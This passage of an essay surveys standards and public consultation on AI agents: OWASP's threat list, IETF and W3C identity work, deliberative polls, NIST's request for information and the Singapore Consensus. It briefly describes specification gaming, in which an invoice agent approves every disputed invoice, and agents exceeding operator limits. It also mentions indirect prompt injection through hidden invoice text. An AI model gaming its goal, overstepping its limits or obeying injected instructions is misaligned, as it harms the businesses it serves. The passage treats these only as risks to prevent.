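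OWASP's agent security group had published a longer catalogue of threats earlier that year. For the top ten, contributors condensed the catalogue into broader risks, compared them with known incidents, and described ways to prevent each. An expert board reviewed the result. The first risk is an attacker changing an agent's goal, as the hidden text in the fraudulent invoice would do. Others include misuse of tools, stolen or excessive permissions, corrupted memory, and people trusting an agent too readily.

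The list's order reflects the contributors' judgement more than a count of losses, because companies rarely publish such figures. Some contributors also sell protection against the listed risks. But the list is free, it needs no vote in a national committee, and integrators can use it without waiting for suppliers to agree. OWASP's vocabulary has also spread. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report from the UN telecommunications agency, uses the same names as OWASP's earlier catalogue for threats such as "intent breaking and goal manipulation" and "memory poisoning".

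OWASP's list is guidance, not a standard that an integrator can pass or fail. It warns of excessive permissions but does not limit how much an invoice agent may pay, and OWASP does not certify agents against it.

### Parallel work at the IETF and W3C

Formal bodies are now working on some of the problems that the protocols left open. At the IETF, the Web Bot Auth group is developing a way for automated programs to prove who runs them. Nottingham (2025) requested the work in *Web Bot Auth* because websites mostly identify programs by their network address or the name they give, and both methods have weaknesses. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, which shows that the cryptographic approach can work in practice. The IETF planned to send the main specifications to its steering group in April 2026, but the Web Bot Auth group was still working on the problem in October.

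*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compares the work at the two bodies and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to say whether AI companies may use their content, but leaves identifying the programs that collect it to another group, Web Bot Auth. The IETF also instructs Web Bot Auth to coordinate with five other groups, including the one responsible for OAuth.

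The work of informal groups overlaps more. Any five people with W3C accounts can start a W3C community group, and the group does not necessarily represent W3C's members. In April 2026, a group on agent identity launched two days after its founders proposed it. Four days later, Yasskin (2026), a Google engineer, asked how its work related to Web Bot Auth. Grego Micha replied for the group and acknowledged that its members might be missing something. Earlier that month, a W3C group on digital credentials had heard a proposal for an identity system built on MCP and, at the same meeting, banned bots from its mailing list, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

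The Agentic AI Foundation, the FIDO Alliance and NIST are also working on agent identity. These efforts may cover different parts of the problem, as Flanagan found for the W3C and IETF, but they still need the same few specialists. Parecki (2026) gives talks on MCP logins and also takes part in the IETF's OAuth group, which helped MCP because he knew which existing standards would solve its problem. A small company or university that cannot send someone to both groups has to choose one and may miss important decisions made in the other.

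### Who arrived late

The banks and public bodies that have to deal with agents' mistakes mostly joined the Agentic AI Foundation after the main design choices had been made. American Express and JPMorgan Chase became Gold members in February 2026, 15 months after Anthropic released MCP. NIST joined between July and October, when the foundation reached 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). As an Associate, NIST can join discussions and contribute its own research, but it can't vote.

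These organisations would probably have requested some of the missing features. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) examines the four official examples of extensions to A2A and finds that none deals with governance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies a related problem for companies that use both A2A and MCP. If the manufacturer's agent delegates a payment with a €5,000 limit to another agent, that limit also has to apply when the second agent calls the bank's tool through MCP. The integrator has to ensure this, even if another company runs the second agent.

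Open procedures let latecomers propose such features. The ITU's report calls for more guidance on protocols from institutions and policymakers. It also suggests that companies keep simple inventories listing each agent's owner and connections, because a full central register would become unworkable. But a feature added now has to work with thousands of existing servers, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that many developers would leave it out unless their customers, hosting company or regulator insisted.

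## 2023 to 2026: asking members of the public how AI agents should behave

Most people who use an AI agent, or receive an email from someone else's, will never write a prototype for MCP or sit on a European standards committee, where civil society groups hold few seats. Some AI companies have therefore asked samples of the public how their systems should behave. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned such projects by 2024, according to Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024). The early projects concerned chatbots, and the later ones agents.

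### Grants and a public constitution

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that people's opinions could change from one day to the next, and that the teams had trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The grants produced methods more than rules, but in August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, after comparing it with the views of about 1,000 people.

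Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what the public wrote. It already used a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. For Collective Constitutional AI, published in October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible principles and add their own. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements. Staff removed duplicates, kept the statements that different groups of voters supported, and reworded them as instructions for a model.

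About half of the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, with the largest differences for disability and physical appearance. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude 3's constitution.

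### How a deliberative poll works

Few people have thought much about what an AI agent should be allowed to do, so an ordinary survey may record little more than first reactions. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a representative group would think if it had time and information. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research by Fishkin and others showing that deliberation often changes average opinions substantially, teaches participants facts, and can make them less polarised on complex policy questions.

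*Beyond Polarization* (2026) explains that polling firms first recruit a sample that resembles the population and pay participants for their time. Participants then answer a survey, usually by rating proposals from 0 to 10, and receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. In the Stanford version, they meet by video in randomly assigned groups. Meta says these groups have eight to ten people and that it helps participants with internet access and childcare where needed.

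Software moderates the discussion by managing the queue of speakers, encouraging quiet people to talk and intervening if someone is abusive. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, everyone takes the survey again. A control group often answers both surveys without taking part in between, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussions from that of the month's news.

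A sample matched to the population by age, sex and education may still differ from it in other ways. For example, people who agree to spend hours discussing AI on video may be more curious about it than those who decline.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run two such polls on generative AI before the industry-wide one. The first, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. The second, a year later, put 19 proposals about agents to nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and had a control group of another 1,033 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025)). Participants wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembered their behaviour, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They also preferred agents that ask clarifying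 questions before producing anything, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

### Six companies and 503 people

The Stanford lab brought Cohere, Oracle and PayPal into the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum alongside Meta. *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* records the two later additions. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions among those who vetted the briefing. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions.

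The proposals covered the tasks people would give an agent, the safeguards they would want, and how an agent should adapt to local culture. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and left them in control, for instance by requiring approval before it finalised an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants liked agents that adapt to local norms, but thought an agent should ask about those norms rather than infer them from someone's language or location.

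These preferences are sensible but too broad for an integrator to tell whether paying a €40 electricity bill is a low-risk task or a financial one.

A separate Meta forum in the same month shows in more detail how such opinions move. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) surveyed 319 Americans before and after they discussed AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. The figures are percentages of participants:

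| Proposal | Support, before and after | Opposition, before and after | No opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide alone what to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
| The glasses choose, but ask permission first | 41.3 → 46.0 | 29.4 → 32.9 | 14.9 → 4.4 |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 3.4 | 10.0 → 1.9 |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 62.7 → 80.4 | 20.6 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 1.7 |
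| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6 → 38.9 | 48.8 → 46.4 | 10.6 → 3.2 |
| No rules on using them in public | 35.8 → 24.3 | 47.9 → 64.5 | 8.3 → 0.4 |

Discussion strengthened opposition to glasses that act alone and to having no rules. Support for and opposition to asking permission both rose because fewer people had no opinion, and the average score moved by only 0.04 points on the ten-point scale. The increase in support for government rules is just as doubtful, since the change in its average score could easily be due to chance. A poll like this can therefore help people form a view without bringing them closer to agreement.

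### Questions of value and questions of method

One argument for polls like these is that experts have no special authority over some of the questions a standard has to answer. An engineer can measure how often an agent asks before it pays, but that does not settle how often it ought to ask. Technical knowledge does not settle what an agent may disclose either. YouGov found that half of the Americans who were likely to shop with an AI agent would share their past purchases with it, while 16 per cent would share no data at all, and neither group has made a technical mistake. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* makes a similar case about political bias, arguing that no process led by experts will produce a definition acceptable to all sides.

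On this view, the public should decide when an agent must ask permission and what it may reveal, and experts should work out how to build and test an agent that complies. Participants would then not have to learn how login tokens work. European product law divides the work in much the same way.

But choosing a method can involve a value judgment. Luciana Benotti, an AI researcher at the Argentine group Fundación Vía Libre, gave an example in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. She described an AI system that decides which families receive an energy subsidy. According to Digital Watch's *WS #283 AI Agents* (2025), Benotti pointed out that standard accuracy scores count every error equally. Paying a family that doesn't need the subsidy wastes some money, while refusing a family that does can leave children without light to study by. An expert who picks an accuracy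 score is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

People's preferences also depend partly on facts they may not know. Someone who wants to approve every action an agent takes might change their mind after learning how often people approve requests without reading them.

### A spending limit

How expensive a purchase must be before an agent has to ask the user seems to be a question for the public. Suppose a household's agent gets one purchase in 100 wrong, each mistake loses the full price, and the user catches 80 per cent of mistakes when the agent asks. Asking then saves an average of 0.8 per cent of the price. If the user would pay 40 cents to avoid an interruption, asking makes sense for purchases over €50.

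A person who minds interruptions four times as much would want a limit of €200. The first user would want the same limit if a better model made only one mistake in 400 purchases. A poll that settled on €50 would therefore be out of date as soon as agents improved. A more useful poll would ask people how they weigh interruptions against losses, and leave experts to measure the error rate and calculate the limit.

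The experts would also have to find out how people behave when the agent asks more often. If a lower limit led to so many requests that the user caught only 30 per cent of mistakes, asking about a €50 purchase would save 15 cents but cost 40 cents. The lower limit might then protect poll participants less, even though it looked safer to them.

Even this calculation ignores how differently the same loss affects people. Losing €50 might irritate one person and make another miss a rent payment, so an average of several hundred answers would suit neither. Letting users set their own limit, as most participants in the glasses forum would probably like, solves part of the problem, but somebody still has to choose the default because many people never change their settings. Some purchases also matter for reasons other than price. A user might want to be asked before an agent buys a €6 medicine for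 a child, but not before it orders €90 of groceries.

Setting the spending limit therefore requires consulting both groups more than once. Polling hundreds of people whenever a new model comes out would be slow and expensive. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested a cheaper method, in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of the people they represent. Most of the 746 participants would still rather have taken part themselves, but participants preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single-model method and direct participation. But an agent had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who are good at writing instructions could get more than their share of influence over the result.

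### Who chooses the questions

The companies that pay for these polls also help choose the questions. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers said the forum would build trust, support industry standards and also improve "product market fit". Market research is a legitimate use of a survey, but customers' wishes do not always match the interests of the people their agents deal with.

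The options a consultation offers can matter as much as its topic. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey that fed into the industry-wide forum, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower (*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*). In the glasses forum, only 46 per cent supported glasses that ask first. The subjects and samples differed, but the glasses forum also offered participants the more popular option of controlling the recording themselves. A company that left out such an option could truthfully report that the public wanted its product to ask permission.

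Taking part also tends to make people more favourable to AI. In all ten national samples that the Stanford lab compared from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. They may simply have learned of uses they hadn't known about. A sponsor would welcome the increase whatever its cause, so it is important that someone else checks the briefing.

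The companies have no duty to act on the answers or, unlike an ISO committee, to respond to them. Meta's account of the industry-wide forum, updated four months after the event, lists the findings but names no product or policy that changed because of them. The Stanford lab's announcement of the results names none either. Meta's main example of a change comes from its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, which it says played a direct role in the addition of an automatic muting tool. In 2023, Democracy Technologies described the companies as "getting ahead of the curve" while governments were still working out how to regulate them.

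The organisers have answered some of these criticisms. Outside experts vet the briefings, and Stanford publishes the results. After earlier complaints, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, the Stanford lab arranged calls with participants from every forum since 2022, and Meta supported independent researchers who wanted to study the data (*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Meta also says the forums deal with long-term questions and may influence decisions only gradually. OpenAI's call for applications, quoted in Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*, described its projects as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation.

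These measures make the discussions fairer and easier to check, but the sponsors still help set the agenda and decide what happens next. Before a poll, sponsors could promise to publish a written response to each finding by a fixed date, so that participants would know whether their answers had any effect.

Public bodies have used similar methods on their own questions. In October 2025 the Stanford lab asked 254 Americans, including 52 from Colorado, about proposals in Colorado's AI act (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. Governments can also frame a discussion to support a policy they have already chosen. But residents can vote out county officials who ignore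 them, while a user's main recourse against a company is to stop using its product.

### From respondents to co-designers

Benotti wanted people to have a say much earlier than a poll allows. At the Internet Governance Forum session, Anne McCormick, a consultant at EY, described growing demand for independent assessments of AI systems. Benotti asked how the workers, teachers and students most affected could carry out such assessments as "meaningful co-designers" of agents, not just sources of data.

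The argument for this is that those people have relevant knowledge. Benotti described a careers-advice agent in Argentine schools that steered students from poor families towards cheaper degrees, although most universities there charge no tuition fees. A teacher would probably have spotted the mistake at once, but a random sample of adults, asked in general terms whether agents should give personalised advice, might well have said yes.

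Affected people can also say whether an agent is worth building. Benotti cited a Stanford study in which 1,500 American workers across 100 occupations did not want to automate almost half of the tasks that current agents offered to do. For example, they were reluctant to let an agent set a meeting's agenda but interested in having one schedule the meeting. Will Carter, who leads AI policy at Google, had presented budgeting and meal planning as chores that agents could take over. Richard Wingfield, who works on technology and human rights at the consultancy BSR, objected that it is important for people to manage money and think about their children's health themselves. Carter replied that agents should carry out the routine parts and leave decisions based on values to people.

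Co-design has drawbacks that polling avoids. A few teachers cannot represent every school, and a company might pick teachers who already like its product. The teachers would also need pay and time away from work, as the trade unions on Europe's AI committee have found. The two methods could still work together, with teachers identifying what can go wrong and a larger sample judging which failures matter most.

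All three organisers of the hour-long session came from the private sector. They said in the session plan, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 WS #283 AI Agents* (2025), that they would take the findings back to product development teams, which left those teams to decide what to do with them.

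## 2026: governments consult on standards for agents

In 2026 the United States, Singapore and Australia all sought outside views specifically on AI agents. In the United States, NIST began with open questions. Singapore began with a text for people to respond to, and Australia with a small study by a research institute. Government agencies can ignore the answers they get, as companies that poll the public can, but agencies can also turn them into guidance that courts, insurers and public buyers use.

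### The American request and the initiative around it

NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, published its request for information in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January and accepted comments until 9 March. It sought comments from deployers, developers and security researchers, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates American standards. The questions covered threats to agents, ways to protect them and test those protections, limits on the systems where agents run, and next steps for governments and researchers.

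The request concerned security in a broad sense. It covered attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, and harm that agents cause without an attacker. One example of such harm is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but not the intent. An invoice agent told to clear a backlog by Friday, for instance, might approve every disputed invoice. The request did not cover whether agents treat job applicants fairly.

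On 17 February CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency supports the first strand by holding technical meetings, looking for gaps in existing standards and writing voluntary guidelines. For the second, it looks for barriers to protocols working together, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects. NIST does the research in the third strand itself, while companies and open-source developers write the standards and protocols in the first two with government help.

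A separate NIST centre for applied cybersecurity published a concept paper on agent identity and took comments until 2 April. The centre asked how companies could use existing login and permission standards to establish which agent is acting and what it may do. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the project may lead to a working demonstration. NIST's identity specialists have since written two articles. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discusses design.

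CAISI also planned online listening sessions in April for health care, finance and education. Applicants had to describe relevant examples or experience by 20 March, which favoured organisations that had already tried agents. The sessions were about barriers to adoption, such as a hospital's reasons for not buying an agent, and were not designed for patients whom agents had served badly. NIST's list of the centre's news and publications up to December includes no report on what participants said.

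### Who answered

Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a guide to the responses from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, counted more than 80 substantive comments. The docket's numbering runs to at least 532, so NIST may have received several hundred items in all, some of them probably short or off the subject. The guide names 71 organisations and projects. Sorting them by their main business gives roughly this breakdown:

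| Kind of respondent | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Firms that both develop models and run large clouds | 3 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| System integrators and business software firms | 13 | Salesforce, ServiceNow, Cognition |
| Security, identity and network firms | 11 | Okta, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare |
| Consultancies and government contractors | 5 | PwC, Booz Allen Hamilton |
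| Other companies | 5 | JPMorgan Chase, Nielsen |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 13 | TechNet, American Bankers Association |
| University researchers | 5 | Princeton, Georgetown's CSET |
| Think tanks and other civil society | 5 | Partnership on AI |
| Regulators and standards bodies | 3 | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Small projects that are hard to classify | 6 | Aegis Protocol |

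Companies and their associations account for 52 of the 71, or almost three-quarters. University researchers and civil society have five each, and the list includes no trade union or consumer organisation. The true share of civil society may be somewhat higher, because Wallsten and Lam listed only filings they found noteworthy. They do not list Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, which discussed how people can keep control of agents, or the Better Identity Coalition's comments, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes. Answering a public request costs far less than sitting on a European committee for three years, yet the mix of participants was no broader, so cost cannot be the only reason why consumer groups and unions stay away from technical consultations.

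### Where should the control sit?

Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework, instead of starting again. They ranked indirect prompt injection, the technique used in the fraudulent invoice, as the main threat, and few trusted the model to resist it. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90 per cent of the time.

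Several respondents therefore asked for at least one "deterministic" control outside the model, meaning an ordinary program that checks each command against a fixed rule. For example, the program might block any payment to a bank account that is not on the supplier register, regardless of what the invoice says or how the model assesses it.

They differed on where to put such controls, and therefore on who would have to build and maintain them. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and browser, wanted a control in the software around the model, which is mostly the integrator's work. Amazon pointed to its own cloud service for managing access, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety that describes several of the submissions (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Under that design, the customer writes the permissions and the cloud provider's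 system applies them. Google also proposed running agents in protected hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing.

If the control is in the agent's software, the manufacturer's integrator has to write and maintain the rule about bank accounts. If it is in the cloud, the manufacturer or its integrator has to set the permissions correctly, and the NSA has warned that cloud customers often misjudge which tasks are theirs. Protected hardware would stop a thief from reading the bank details, but it would not detect a payment to the wrong account. A careful company might want all three controls, but ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. If guidance did assume that, a small integrator might have to buy the controls from one of the firms that had recommended them.

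Respondents' proposals on identity also tended to match what they sell. Okta, which sells login services, wanted every agent to have its own managed identity. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed tying agents' names to domains. Both firms know the subject well, and their commercial interest does not make either idea bad. Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process now, because the respondents come from so many parts of the industry. They worry more that NIST will choose one design and every other firm will have to build around it.

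Trade associations also asked NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications firms, argued that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without improving safety much. But as Wallsten and Lam point out, a court might use NIST's guidance to decide whether a company had been careless, and insurers or federal buyers might require companies to follow it. Duties set out in voluntary guidance can therefore become expensive for the companies responsible for them, which gives each company a reason to want those duties assigned to others.

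### What NIST adopted

| Date in 2026 | NIST's output |
|---|---|
| May | Summary of the responses |
| 27 August | First article on agent identity |
| October | Ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents |
| 27 October | Second article on agent identity |
| 2 November | Report on a May workshop about AI incidents |
| 9 November | Draft guide to attacks on agents |

NIST published its summary about ten weeks after comments closed. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards.

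The clearest match between a submission and a later text is in the definition of "incident". Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that the existing federal definitions, which are mainly about intruders and breaches of security rules, did not fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. In October, CAISI's successor and two other US agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The submissions may not have been the only influence, since more than 400 people had discussed AI incidents at NIST's workshop on 14 May.

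The definition of a control incident leaves out attacks that use hidden instructions, the threat that respondents ranked first. If an invoice agent pays a stranger without any prompting, that can be a control incident. If it makes the payment because of hidden text in an invoice, the agencies treat the attacker as having instructed it, so the payment falls under ordinary cybersecurity guidance. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but the manufacturer loses the same money in both cases. NIST is addressing attacks separately in a draft that it opened for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

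The October document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies advise them to give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict it to approved network addresses where possible, rehearse for incidents and be able to stop the agent quickly. After an incident, they should work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, so the integrator of an invoice agent, for example, has to work out which parts are relevant.

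In December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask companies to open a channel for reports from affected third parties, but every practice is voluntary, so a company that prefers not to tell victims anything can choose not to open one.

NIST has not chosen between the submissions' positions on who should carry which duty. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the tasks for the future. That was in November, ten months after the request for information and almost three years after OpenAI asked for agreed duties for each party.

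### From CAISI to CAISSI

"SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

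The new vocabulary is awkward for standards work, which depends on shared definitions. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds, but under the October definition, an agent that pays invoices is an SI agent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Foreign committees that want to refer to American guidance will have to search for both terms.

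An earlier name change, in June 2025, had more to do with policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) took the removal of "safety" as a sign that the government now cared more about innovation, speed and international competition than about long-term risk and public accountability.

The centre's mandate partly supports that reading. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It must also represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The US Department of Commerce used the same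 words about CAISI in 2025, so this task predates the new name. The mandate still includes serious safety work, such as evaluating whether models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

The mandate does not prevent the centre from consulting consumer groups or universities, but it gives companies a standing relationship that those groups lack. The clause on foreign regulation may also make other countries less willing to accept the centre's proposals. A European delegate on an ISO committee could reasonably wonder whether an American draft on agent logs reflects the best evidence or an instruction to keep foreign rules light.

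The centre also lost its director in July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned after three months and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

### Meetings or specifications

The initiative can be criticized for offering meetings when companies needed specifications. When comments on the request closed, integrators had been using MCP for 16 months, and many had put servers online without requiring a login. Cybersecurity Dive reports that groups representing banks and software companies asked NIST to publish reference implementations, working examples that a company can copy. NIST has instead produced summaries, terminology and voluntary practices, none of which sets a requirement that an agent could meet or fail.

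NIST has good reason to gather evidence before setting standards. TechNet, a technology trade association, favoured working in stages, with practical guidance and testing in real conditions. Several respondents said that methods for logging and observing agents were still underdeveloped. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time, well above what current agents achieve. If NIST wrote 99.9 per cent into a standard now, two laboratories would probably test the same agent on different tasks and get different results.

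A premature specification can also do damage. If NIST had endorsed MCP's self-registration of programs in 2025, federal contracts might have kept requiring it long after the protocol's maintainers deprecated it.

These arguments apply much better to tests of how an agent behaves than to controls on what it can access. Requiring a program to refuse a login token issued for a different service takes no new research, and respondents already agreed that agents should have no more access than they need. NIST could have published a working example of such controls while it studied how to test behavior. Its identity project may still produce one, since the project starts from login standards that companies already use.

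### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), unlike NIST, started with a text. In January 2026, the month of NIST's request, it published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and invited organisations to respond with comments and case studies. Publishing a text first gives people something definite to correct, but it also settles the outline before most of them have commented, whereas NIST's respondents could try to influence which topics NIST took up.

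The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit the risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users. It advises developers to restrict the tools each agent can use and to enforce the restriction through logins and permissions. It also recommends that organisations extend their identity systems to agents, to track what each agent does and establish who is accountable for it.

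The manufacturer could follow this without waiting for anyone else. It would let the invoice agent read purchase orders and prepare payments but not change a supplier's bank details, and it would name the manager responsible for the agent. It would still depend on its integrator to build in those restrictions.

Other Singaporean agencies have added detail. In a draft supplement on agents, the Cyber Security Agency advises giving each agent in a system its own permissions. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, sorts risks by what an agent can do, so an agent that can send money gets more scrutiny than one that can only search.

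### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus found

Singapore also used its working relations with both the United States and China. In May 2026 it hosted a second international meeting of AI safety researchers, and in July they published the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Officials or state researchers from China, the EU, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea also took part. No one from a US government agency is on the list of contributors.

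A companion report deals with agents. Bengio and colleagues looked for practices that several companies, governments or researchers had recommended or adopted independently. They started from lists of dangers by OWASP and by a Chinese standards committee, and from *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance by several national cybersecurity agencies. From these they derived ten principles. Agents should

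- have no more access than a task needs,
- carry a traceable identity,
- leave records that an auditor can check,
- pass suitable tests before release,
- withstand attacks,
- remain stable when they work with other agents,
- stay within their limits while running,
- be possible to interrupt,
- show people what they are doing, and
- leave important decisions to a person.

Agreement is strongest on the first three, which an integrator can build in at the design stage. Bengio and colleagues call limited access one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Singapore, the US and several Chinese bodies all recommend it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek restrict what their agents can reach. Bengio and colleagues also find regulators and standards bodies moving towards a common minimum of automatic, tamper-evident logs that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Testing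 practice is less settled, and the behaviour of many agents together is still largely a research question.

This evidence is weaker because its sources are not all independent. IMDA supplied part of the meeting's secretariat and a member of its steering committee, and the evidence of convergence includes IMDA's own framework, along with several companies' answers to NIST's request. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory. Still, rival companies and governments have little reason to coordinate their advice on limited access, so their agreement on it probably reflects experience.

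There is also broad agreement that agents should have a traceable identity, but not on how to design it. In a 2026 guide, China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up any agent's developer, abilities and certificates. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards and also answered NIST's request, wants an agent to carry proof of its own identity and that of the person it acts for. OpenAI signs its agent's web requests, and Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs. An integrator could follow the principle in each country and still have to build several identity systems.

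### Why no single party is enough

For each principle, the companion report sets out what the different parties should do, which NIST had left for later. It calls the system integrator the "agent developer". Three of the principles show the pattern:

| | Limited access | Traceable identity | Checkable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No separate task | Document the model's origin and announce important changes | No separate task |
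| System integrator | Limit permissions to the current task and check each use of a tool | Build the system that issues credentials | Record inputs, commands and results |
| Deployer | Decide which actions need fresh approval | Manage credentials and renew them when the agent changes | Protect the logs and watch them for problems |
| Cloud provider | Supply isolated computing environments | Make credentials useless outside the approved environment | No separate task |

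The table shows why Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can make an agent reliable and secure. If a thief copies the invoice agent's credentials, only the cloud provider can make them useless on another computer. The integrator and the manufacturer are responsible for limiting what the agent itself may do with them. The integrator can build an approval step for new bank details, but a manager in a hurry can switch it off. Huawei's cloud business warns customers who install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against a shortcut of this kind, granting every permission with one click.

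Open-source agents make it harder to divide responsibility. A developer that runs its own agent can keep it in an isolated environment, but when anyone can download the software, whoever installs it has to do this, and that may be a single employee with no security training.

The companion report still leaves some duties without a fixed owner. Isolation is the job of whoever controls the product people use, which may be the developer, the integrator, or the deployer together with its cloud provider. When several companies' agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent, but it is unclear who should do this if no one runs such software. The report also leaves organisations to decide what happens to an agent's permissions when the agent keeps working after the person who authorised it logs out.

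The Singapore Consensus is not binding, and it acknowledges the limits of agreement among experts. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Experts therefore now share a view of what to do, at least about limiting access.

### Agents from different organisations

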